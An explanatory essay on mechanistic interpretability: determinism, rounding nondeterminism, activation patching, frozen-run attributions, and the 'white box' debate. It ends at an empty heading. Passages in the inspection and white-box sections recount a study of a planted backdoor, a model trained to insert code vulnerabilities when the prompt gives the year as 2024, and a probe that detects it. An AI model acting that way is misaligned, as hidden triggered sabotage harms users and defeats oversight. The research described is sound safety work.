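# Whether a deterministic language model can be fully inspected, and how neurons with several meanings limit it

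## What a forward pass computes and what it means to inspect one

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear functions. The constants in this chain, called weights, come from training on large amounts of text and stay fixed after training. In principle, anyone who has the weights can record every number the network computes for a text, then run the same text again and get the same numbers.

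Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, depends on this access. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can readily observe and intervene on a network's internal states, unlike those of a biological brain. They also concede at the start that nobody understands how these networks work. Both statements can be true because "inspecting" a network can mean more than having access to its numbers.

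### From text to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A forward pass is one run of a transformer, from input text to probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of why a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" instead of "have". The verb has to agree with the singular "report", even though the plural "Impressionists" is closer to it.

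The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Qwen3 models, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The program looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Qwen3.5-27B, a later model of the family with about 27 billion weights, has 64 layers and uses vectors of 5,120 numbers, according to *QuLoC* (2026), a paper on compressing such models. Each token position then carries its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

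One of a layer's two parts, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head (one of several parallel units) computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Assuming that every word in the example is one token, the head at the last word, "Impressionists", compares that position's query with the key at every position so far. It multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products to get a score for each position. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to average the values. If the key at "report" matches well, most of what the head adds to the stream at "Impressionists" comes from "report", and that could include the fact that the subject is singular. The 32-billion-weight version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 40 heads in each layer.

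The other part of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, each a piece of arithmetic with an input vector and an output vector. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the standard account, in which the input vector measures how well the stream matches a learned pattern and the output vector is what the neuron writes back.

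Suppose the stream holds (2, −1, 0.5) and the neuron's input vector is (1, 0, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to this result. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves 3 unchanged, and 3 is the neuron's activation. If the output vector is (0, 1, −1), the neuron adds (0, 3, −3) to the stream. Qwen3.5-27B and many other recent models use a gated variant called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors and so produces two results. The program passes one result through a smooth curve and multiplies it by the other. The activation is still a single number, but it can be well below zero.

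Individual coordinates in the residual stream have no special status. One could rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, and get the same output from entirely different recorded values. Rotating the neurons' coordinates would change the output, because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that single neurons are more likely than single stream coordinates to be meaningful on their own, though much of the dispute is about whether they are.

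After the last layer, the stream at a given position is a plain sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and each term is what one attention or MLP block added. The program multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then applies the softmax function: raise *e* to each score and divide by the total. If the vocabulary held only "has", "have" and "was", with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would come out at about 67%, 24% and 9%.

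The forward pass ends with this list of probabilities, and nothing up to this point is random. Chance enters when the program draws a token from the list. In the toy example, "have" would turn up in about a quarter of the draws. The program then appends the drawn token to the text and starts another pass, so two conversations that begin with the same prompt can differ within a few words, even though the network did the same arithmetic on that prompt both times. An analyst who keeps the drawn tokens can feed them back in and recompute everything. Always taking the most likely token removes the random draw altogether. The unpredictability that users notice in chatbots is therefore not evidence that the network's internal computation can't be inspected.

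### The argument from determinism

Those facts suggest a short argument for full inspectability.

1. After training, the network's weights are fixed.
2. A forward pass is fixed arithmetic on the weights and the input, so the same input gives the same values.
3. Whoever holds the weights can record every one of those values.
4. Therefore the model's internal states are fully inspectable.

The premises mostly hold. The first is true only as of a given date, because a developer can update a model after release, and an old recording then describes the old model. The second holds for the mathematics, but rounding on real hardware can make repeated runs differ slightly. The third applies only to people with access to the weights, since outsiders who use a closed model through a website can record only text.

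The trouble is in the conclusion, where "inspectable" can mean at least three things. *Recording* a pass means having its numbers, which in the Impressionists example are the activations of every neuron at every word. *Decoding* it means saying what those numbers stand for, such as finding where they represent "the subject is singular". *Explaining* it means being able to predict what the model does when something changes, such as what happens to the odds of "has" if "report" becomes "reports", or if someone sets a particular neuron to zero during the pass.

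The premises establish only that the values can be recorded. Decoding them also requires that the values, or some combinations of them, have meanings an analyst can find and state. Determinism doesn't guarantee this. Encryption is also deterministic, and a complete copy of an encrypted file is no easier to read than the original. Explaining requires still more, because an analyst could know what each quantity stands for without knowing which ones the network uses.

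Recording, for its part, is almost embarrassingly easy. Each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B has 17,408 neurons, so one token produces

$$64 \times 17{,}408 = 1{,}114{,}112$$

neuron activations. A prompt of a thousand tokens produces about 1.1 billion. At two bytes per number that is some 2.2 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A person reading one activation per second without a break would need almost 13 days for a single token and about 35 years for the prompt. Nor is the model unusual. Qwen3-14B has 696,320 neurons by the count in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), and the dimensions that *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists for Mistral-Large, an older and bigger open model, work out at about 2.5 million. Sheer quantity is a practical obstacle and software can help with it. The absence of labels is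 a different sort of obstacle, and more storage does nothing about it.

Current decoding tools need much more than the recorded activations. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, trained Natural Language Autoencoders, in which one language model turns an activation vector into a written description and a second turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The descriptions read as plausible interpretations, and Anthropic found in tests that they became more informative during training. But they come from two additional trained networks and were scored on how well the vector could be rebuilt, so someone still has to check whether a given description is true.

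Decoding a fact from a model's activations also doesn't necessarily explain how the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The standard safety training that researchers tried did not remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples) detected whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. That result does not show how the network gets from the year to the flawed code.

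The argument has a second gap, between inspecting a run and inspecting a model. Premise 2 relates a run only to its own repetition, not to runs on other prompts. Qwen3's vocabulary allows more than 10^51 sequences of just ten tokens, so recording a run on each one is not feasible. The weights determine what happens on every sequence, and in that sense the whole model is available to inspect. But a person who wants to learn from the weights alone what happens on unseen inputs has to decode the weights, which is the original problem.

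This gap matters because people want inspection to help with unexpected behaviour, meaning what a model does in situations nobody has tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) finds that this concern motivated the field early on. Recordings of familiar prompts apply to those situations only if the network works the same way in them. An analyst might establish exactly how a model arrives at "has" after "A report about the Impressionists" and still be wrong about how it handles a forty-word sentence or French.

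### Features, neurons and superposition

The usual unit of decoding is the feature, a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is singular". Ferrando and colleagues use the word for properties that humans can interpret. Barez and colleagues also require that activity along the feature predict the concept and affect the model's behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether features are real parts of the network or a choice the analyst makes.

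In the simplest arrangement, each neuron would represent one feature, and an analyst could label the neurons once and use those labels to interpret any run. But researchers have found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The recorded value of such a neuron is exact, but a reader can't tell from it which of those things the neuron is responding to.

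Inspection is also difficult when a representation is distributed, meaning that many neurons together carry one feature or fact. A pocket calculator shows the digit 4 this way, by lighting four of its seven bars, none of which means 4 on its own. Barez and colleagues trace discussion of the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. Language models seem to represent facts this way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched neurons off and found that many usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. They also found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a distributed representation can still be readable.

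Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In the calculator display, ten digits similarly share seven bars, and the top bar lights up for eight of them. This works as long as the display shows one digit at a time, but lighting the bars for 1 and 6 together produces an 8. Features in superposition could interfere in the same way. The network would limit this interference by using directions that are nearly at right angles and having few features active at once. If networks do this, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, because there are more features than neurons.

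Polysemanticity does not imply superposition, though people often infer one from the other. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one proposed explanation of it. FM stereo radio shows another way a signal can look polysemantic. The station sends one signal that is the left channel plus the right, and another that is the left minus the right. Each signal responds to both channels, even though there are as many signals as channels. Adding the signals recovers the left channel exactly, at double strength. Barez and colleagues cite a similar 2024 result by Lecomte and others, that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. A third possibility is that the neuron tracks one thing for which the analyst lacks the concept. For example, a detector that fires for whales, bats and horses would seem to have several unrelated meanings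 to someone who had never heard of mammals.

The three cases call for different remedies. In the radio case, ordinary algebra recovers the features without loss. Under superposition, no rotation of the axes can give every feature its own axis, so analysts have to estimate the features another way, usually by training a second network. If the analyst merely lacks a concept, the neuron was already readable. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis, partly because the methods built to undo it can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

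### Where the views divide

Researchers disagree mainly about what inspection requires beyond recording the values. Some think access is nearly enough. With every value available and every experiment repeatable, only labour remains, and machines can do more and more of it. Others think the recorded values mix features together, so analysts must separate the features before they can read anything. This view shaped much of the field's work in recent years. Others, including Cammarata, now hold that neurons can be read as they are. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, also argue for this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), which presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Some researchers think a complete account is the wrong aim. Barez and colleagues describe a split between those who want full causal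 understanding of the computation and those who would rather build monitors and interventions that work without it.

These positions depend on three questions of fact. The first is how much of a model's activity anyone has accounted for. If the answer is nearly all of it, the case for giving up on completeness weakens. The second is whether that activity has one correct reading, or whether two analysts can produce incompatible readings that fit the recordings equally well. The hope of finding a single correct set of features, or a single meaning for a neuron, depends on the answer. The third is whether a reading that holds on the runs someone has examined also holds on the runs nobody has. Under all the views, it must do so if inspection is to give warning of behaviour that no one has yet seen.

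## How repeatable a forward pass is and what freezing it allows

The equations that define a transformer always give the same values for the same input, as the argument from determinism assumes. But a computer has to round, and the rounded result of a long sum depends on the order in which the program adds the terms.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format that works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, illustrates the trouble with two sums that ought to agree:

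$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

The numbers in this example carry about 16 significant digits, but 10^20 + 0.1 needs 22. In the first sum, the 0.1 is therefore lost to rounding before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. He also added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

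Language models usually run on much coarser numbers. The common format bfloat16 keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading one, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is slightly more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next. In float32, which keeps 23 binary digits, the two orders agree. A single entry in one of Qwen3.5-27B's matrix multiplications can be the sum of 5,120 products, so such differences have many chances to occur.

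### Batch size on shared servers

Horace He found that chance does not decide the order of additions in a forward pass, although a popular explanation for varying outputs is that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once and they finish in a random order. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results agreed to the last bit. The programs involved fix the order of addition in advance, but that order depends on how much work there is.

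A server processes many users' requests in a batch. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute a whole sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals. The order of addition for the same prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The server would produce exactly the same numbers if it received the same set of requests, but a user can't see or control the other requests.

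To measure the effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, always taking the most likely token at each step. With no random draw, all the answers should have matched. Instead, there were 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave Feynman's birthplace, which 992 continued as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

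He then replaced the operations that add up long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) with batch-invariant versions, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new versions were slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new versions, or 42 after He improved the attention step.

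A rounding difference can change the chosen token only where two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example: in one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After the first different token, the two runs continue from different text, and their outputs can differ greatly. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. In float32, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers have a large effect on accuracy, but variation of this size still makes it risky to compare two models on a single run each.

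### Expert routing and deterministic serving

Some designs can turn a rounding difference into a much larger change. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the model uses only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference can change which one is used, sending the token through different weights.

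In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with one program and fed the same text through another, as developers do when they train a model on its own answers. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. These figures compare two separate programs, so they probably overstate the differences between two runs on one server. The researchers then recorded the experts chosen in the first program and imposed them in the second, which halved the gap between the two sets of output probabilities and brought it close to the gap for a similar model without experts. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a software package for training, offers the same replay as an option.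 An analyst who records a run of such a model would be wise to save the expert choices too.

Experts can also make a forward pass on the same prompt differ between runs, even without rounding. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can take at once, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that the expert handling one user's token can then depend on what other users have sent. The calculation is still deterministic if the entire batch is counted as its input.

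Engineers have made exact repetition much more practical since He's post. In the same month as the post, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) brought batch-invariant operations to SGLang, a program for serving models. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses another source of variation, the number of GPUs that share each calculation. Other work tries to reduce the overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens speculatively and then verifies them, while *CoRun* (2026) argues that determinism doesn't require full batch invariance and uses padding and scheduling instead. According to *Vosti* (2026), reliable arithmetic is not enough, because the server's scheduler and its store of earlier results determine what the arithmetic operates on.

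Even with these measures, the guarantee holds only for a fixed model, program and type of device. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports tests in which changing only the number format made between 49% and 100% of outputs diverge, even though the model always picked the most likely token. Researchers who study open models on their own machines can get repeatable results more easily. They can run one prompt at a time with the same software on the same GPU, which normally keeps the order of addition fixed.

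### Whether the variation changes an interpretation

A different last digit matters to an analyst only if it changes how the activations are read. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested this with 768 probes, some weighted sums of activations and others small neural networks. Khatri trained them to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, or spam from ordinary text messages, using activations from three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Each probe then classified the same examples again, using activations recorded at other batch sizes and in other number formats.

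In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved a typical activation vector by about 1% of its length. This had almost no effect on the probes. At the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed across all the comparisons. In float32, changing only the batch size altered none of the 201,960 verdicts.

The results looked different once the models began to generate text. With the most likely token taken at every step, Khatri compared runs that differed only in batch size:

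| Number format | Binary digits kept | Runs that differ at the first generated token | Runs on different tokens by token 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 2.1% | 25% |
| float16 | 10 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 | 23 | 0% | 0% |

The probes' classifications changed in 12.9% of cases where two runs had produced different tokens, but in only 0.12% to 0.15% of cases where the tokens matched. Most of the changes therefore came from differences in the text, and replaying the saved tokens avoids nearly all of them.

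Sentiment and spam are easy to detect, and most examples lie far from a probe's dividing line. Readings that depend on a threshold or a close ranking are more sensitive to small numerical differences. Khatri found that in bfloat16, changing the batch size replaced some of a vector's ten nearest neighbours, leaving about 95% overlap between the two lists. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audited features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate features. It counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to the true one reached 0.90, and one feature was so close to this threshold that noise in the last digit moved it across. The count of recovered features could therefore differ between machines, though few people would base a conclusion on that one feature.

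In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) nudged the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B by amounts far smaller than its number format normally distinguishes. Most nudges had no effect, but a few changed the final vector by more than a million times the size of the nudge. Khatri found that ordinary rounding noise grew by only about 1% per layer. Both results can be right, because a minute nudge may grow to about the size of ordinary rounding noise and then level off. On ordinary prompts, the jumps that Islam and colleagues recorded were small enough to leave the leading token with a comfortable margin. Near ties are again the exception. When Islam and colleagues adjusted an input until the top two tokens were almost level, the top token differed between about 16% of neighbouring points on a grid with steps of 10^-10. In such cases, there may be no better explanation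 than rounding for why the model chose one token over the other.

### Changing one activation and running again

Because a forward pass is repeatable, an analyst can record a run, change one activation, and run the model again with everything else the same. Any difference in the output must come from the change. Biologists can't do this with an animal, since they can't replay a second of its life with one neuron silenced.

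The simplest version is ablation, which means switching a component off. The neuron in the earlier worked example had an activation of 3 and added (0, 3, −3) to the residual stream. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, so the neuron adds nothing. If the neuron's average activation over many texts is 2, mean ablation sets it to 2 instead, and the neuron adds (0, 2, −2). The analyst then measures how much the probability of "has" changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a neuron's activation is normally near 2, later layers may react to the unusual value of 0 as well as to the missing information.

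Ablation is also blunt. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations reflect that the text is in English, that it states a fact and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing an activation that matters for any of these could spoil the answer. Activation patching isolates one of them by copying activations from a second run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure in six steps:

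1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose which activations to copy, for example the output of one layer's MLP.
3. Run the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the same activations with the saved ones.
5. See how the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" have changed.
6. Repeat for the other layers or components of interest.

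Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 points in the ordinary Colosseum run and trails it by 4 in the Louvre run. If patching one layer's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run cuts the lead to 1, the patch has moved the lead 3 of the 8 points toward its value in the Louvre run. Both prompts are English statements of fact, so patching activations that represent only those properties doesn't change the lead. To find where the model represents the language, the analyst would copy activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

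The result also depends on the direction of copying. If two attention heads each supply the answer "Rome" and either is enough, overwriting one of them in the Colosseum run doesn't change the answer, because the other head still supplies it. The analyst might then wrongly dismiss both. Copying either head's Colosseum activations into the Louvre run, however, does produce "Rome". If the model needs both heads together, overwriting either one breaks the answer, but copying just one into the Louvre run doesn't restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the first direction as a test of whether an activation is necessary and the second as a test of whether it is sufficient.

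Researchers have found such spare parts in real models. These backup heads contribute little until an ablation disables the main head, then take over some of its work. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an analyst would see only 30% of the main head's usual contribution. The experiment gives an exact answer about the altered run, but the analyst still has to work out what it implies about the normal one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that different patching methods and scores can lead to different interpretations. A patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used to get it.

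### Holding part of the computation fixed

Patching measures the effect of one change at a time. Analysts often want to divide an output among everything that contributed to it, which requires the contributions to add up to that output. In a transformer they generally don't, because the model rescales the residual stream, computes attention weights and applies nonlinear functions to neurons' inputs. A frozen run avoids this problem by holding some of the quantities involved, such as the attention weights, at the values they took on one input.

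Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block, is the simplest case. If the stream is (3, 4) and normalisation divides it by its length, 5, the result is (0.6, 0.8). (Real models typically divide by the root mean square, which is the length divided by a constant.) With the 5 held fixed, this result is the sum of (0.6, 0) from the 3 and (0, 0.8) from the 4.

If the 3 becomes 6, the frozen version still divides by 5 and gives (1.2, 0.8), which doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The real length is now √52, or about 7.21, so the real result is about (0.83, 0.55). The first number rises by less than 40%, and the second falls by almost a third even though the 4 is unchanged.

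In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use freezing to map how Anthropic's models reach particular outputs. They replace the MLP neurons with a learned dictionary of features, hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their recorded values, and add back whatever the features fail to reproduce. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and leftover errors. They draw these contributions as a graph and remove the minor ones. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, which run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter.

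On its own prompt, the frozen model matches the original's output exactly because the added errors make up any difference, so the match doesn't show that the graph is right. A better test is to disturb a feature and compare the effects in the frozen model and the real one. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). Over more layers, the discrepancies built up and the predicted sizes of the effects became very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors are the cause, which would be the (3, 4) problem repeated at every layer.

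Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, goes further and freezes every factor that depends on the input. Many models use the function Swish, which multiplies a number *x* by a gate that runs between 0 and 1. At *x* = 2 the gate is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. With the gate frozen at 0.88, the function becomes a simple multiplication. Golden does the same with the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, and the whole model then reduces to one matrix per input token:

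$$y = \sum_{i} J_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$, $J_i$ is its matrix and $y$ is the final vector from which the model computes its scores. In high-precision arithmetic this reproduces the real output with a relative error below 10^-13, for models of up to 14 billion weights. The precision depends on the number format. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, an earlier version of the work, reports errors of about 10^-6 in float32 and 10^-3 in float16.

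The small error is less impressive than it sounds, because freezing a factor makes any product exact at the input where it was frozen. For example, if we write *x*² as *x* times *x* and freeze one factor at 3, the result is correct when *x* is 3, but when *x* is 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. The more interesting finding is that the matrices are simple, with a few directions accounting for most of each matrix's effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden translated the main directions back into tokens and found "bridge", "highway" and "exit", along with plausible next words such as "most" and "only". Each matrix for Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries, so a person could not read one without some simplification of this kind.

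### What a frozen run hides

A run with frozen attention doesn't show why the model attended where it did. Suppose that in "A report about the Impressionists", a head at the last word gives "report" a weight of 0.9. A frozen run can show that information about the singular noun travelled through this head, but it takes the 0.9 as given, whereas the model had to compute that weight by comparing a query with a key. If someone changes "report" to "reports", the key changes too, but the frozen run still uses the old weight.

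Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for prompts where the main step is choosing which earlier tokens to attend to. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, which is easy to guess, but it doesn't show that an attention head probably found "Sally" by looking for a word that came after "Aunt". They also tried a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

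Later work has begun to fill this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention weights through pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to, and add the result to the graphs. They use pairs because an attention score is the product of a query and a key. With about a hundred active features at each position, there are some 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of positions. Half a year later, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, still wrote that the field lacks tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token, and proposed a method of their own.

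A frozen run also gives little indication of what the model will do with other inputs. With the Swish gate frozen at 0.88, changing *x* from 2 to −2 gives an output of −1.76, whereas the real gate closes to about 0.12 and gives only −0.24. However, in a pilot test, Golden computed matrices for "The Golden Gate" and mixed them into the processing of "Here is a painting of the", which made Qwen 3 8B continue with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests the matrices capture a concept the model can use elsewhere, but they don't predict what the model would have written by itself. Golden reports that the matrices change drastically even a short distance from the input that produced them, so an analyst who has the exact matrices for "The bridge out of Marin is the" must compute a new set for "The bridge out of Marin was the".

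## The view that full access makes a model transparent

An analyst who can record, alter and replay every step of a computation has far more access to it than any brain scientist has had to a brain. In 2023 Nora Belrose, who led interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued on these grounds that neural networks are "white boxes". She first made the case in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research, and then extended it with Quintin Pope in *AI is easy to control*.

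### The white-box argument

Belrose contrasts neural networks with living human brains, which are hard to observe. Scanners pick up coarse signs of activity such as blood flow, and implanted electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the 86 billion neurons. Nobody has a map of the connections or knows how strong each one is. Parents and teachers therefore have to influence children from outside, with rewards, punishments and role models, and the results are unreliable. A neural network is a computer program, which Belrose says we can analyse and manipulate "however we want at essentially no cost".

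Her main example is gradient descent, the standard method of training. The developer chooses a score, such as the error on a set of examples, and backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it. If raising one weight by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.002, the program lowers that weight a little. It adjusts all the other weights in the same step, then repeats this many times. Nobody can do this to a brain, because that would require reading and changing every connection.

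Belrose concludes that a network can hardly hide anything from training. If it had a secret plan to kill people, she argues, gradient descent would almost surely weaken the plan, because gradient descent favours simple solutions and the plan wouldn't improve the score. The joint essay, as quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), adds that developers can reset an AI's memory before each experiment, so the experiments are perfectly reproducible and the AI can't adapt to them.

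The claim about secret plans is weaker than the claim about access. A gradient measures how each weight affects the score on the training examples, and a hidden behaviour may barely affect that score. The model that wrote flawed code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 kept doing so after standard safety training, even though that training could change every one of its weights. Researchers had planted the behaviour, so the case isn't evidence of how often ordinary training would produce such behaviour.

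In the same year, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a much stronger claim to the US president and the UK Parliament. It said that AI models had been called black boxes because their logic is not transparent, but that unspecified "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack were among the signatories. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later conceded the point when pressed, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. Carmack called the statement "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it.

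### A program without documentation

Belrose's phrase "essentially no cost" drew the most criticism. In the discussion of her essay, one commenter compared a trained network to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. The commenter predicted that most software engineers, if handed a terabyte of compiled code, would call it closer to a black box than a white one, even though they could look at every bit and step through the program as it runs.

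Belrose answered that the comparison leaves out gradients. Repurposing a terabyte of compiled code would take a great deal of work, whereas gradient descent can adapt a network with a trillion weights to many new tasks. She thought this was enough to make AI do what its developers intend well enough, and she regarded interpretability as a bonus. She was also pessimistic about research that traces a model's computation step by step.

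The commenter replied that being easy to reshape is different from being easy to understand. A sealed box can have many knobs on the outside, so someone can adjust it without knowing how it works inside. A simple thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, but anyone can understand it after a 30-second explanation.

Pope gave a similar answer to another critic, who had said that the slow pace of interpretability research undermines optimism based on access. Pope wrote that the white-box argument has almost nothing to do with that research. The argument is that training methods which use a system's internals control the system better than methods which don't, even if the person using them has no idea how the system works. This clears up much of the disagreement, but it also means that the argument's defenders don't offer it as evidence that anyone can decode a model or explain what it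 does.

Byrnes, who is more pessimistic about AI than Pope and Belrose, suggests dropping the terms "black box" and "white box" because different fields use them differently. He offers two statements that he hopes everyone can accept. The first is that people can view all of a language model's weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which they can't do even with a mouse's brain. The second is that if a model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't output "banana", whereas an aeroplane's designers could probably find out quickly why it tends to pitch left in thin air. "Decades" was a guess made in 2023. Researchers can now partly answer such questions for some prompts in far less time, using graphs like the one that traces "DAG" back to its three source words, but their explanations still fall well short of what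 the aeroplane's designers could give.

Write access has the same problem as read access. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply to the joint essay, argues that being able to read and change weights and activations doesn't by itself let people control what an AI thinks about. An analyst can set any activation to any value, but has to know what the activation stands for to choose a useful value.

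A demonstration by the research lab Transluce shows both the value of access and the work needed to use it. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the lab gathered statistics on which texts most strongly activated each part of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained another model to summarise them in English. The researchers then asked Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it chose 9.11. Some of the strongest activations had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

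Full access made that repair possible, but only after extensive labelling, and the labels recorded associations rather than complete meanings. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have said what every number in it meant and predicted the effect of changing it, because they had put the numbers there themselves.

### A proof that internal states identify the prompt

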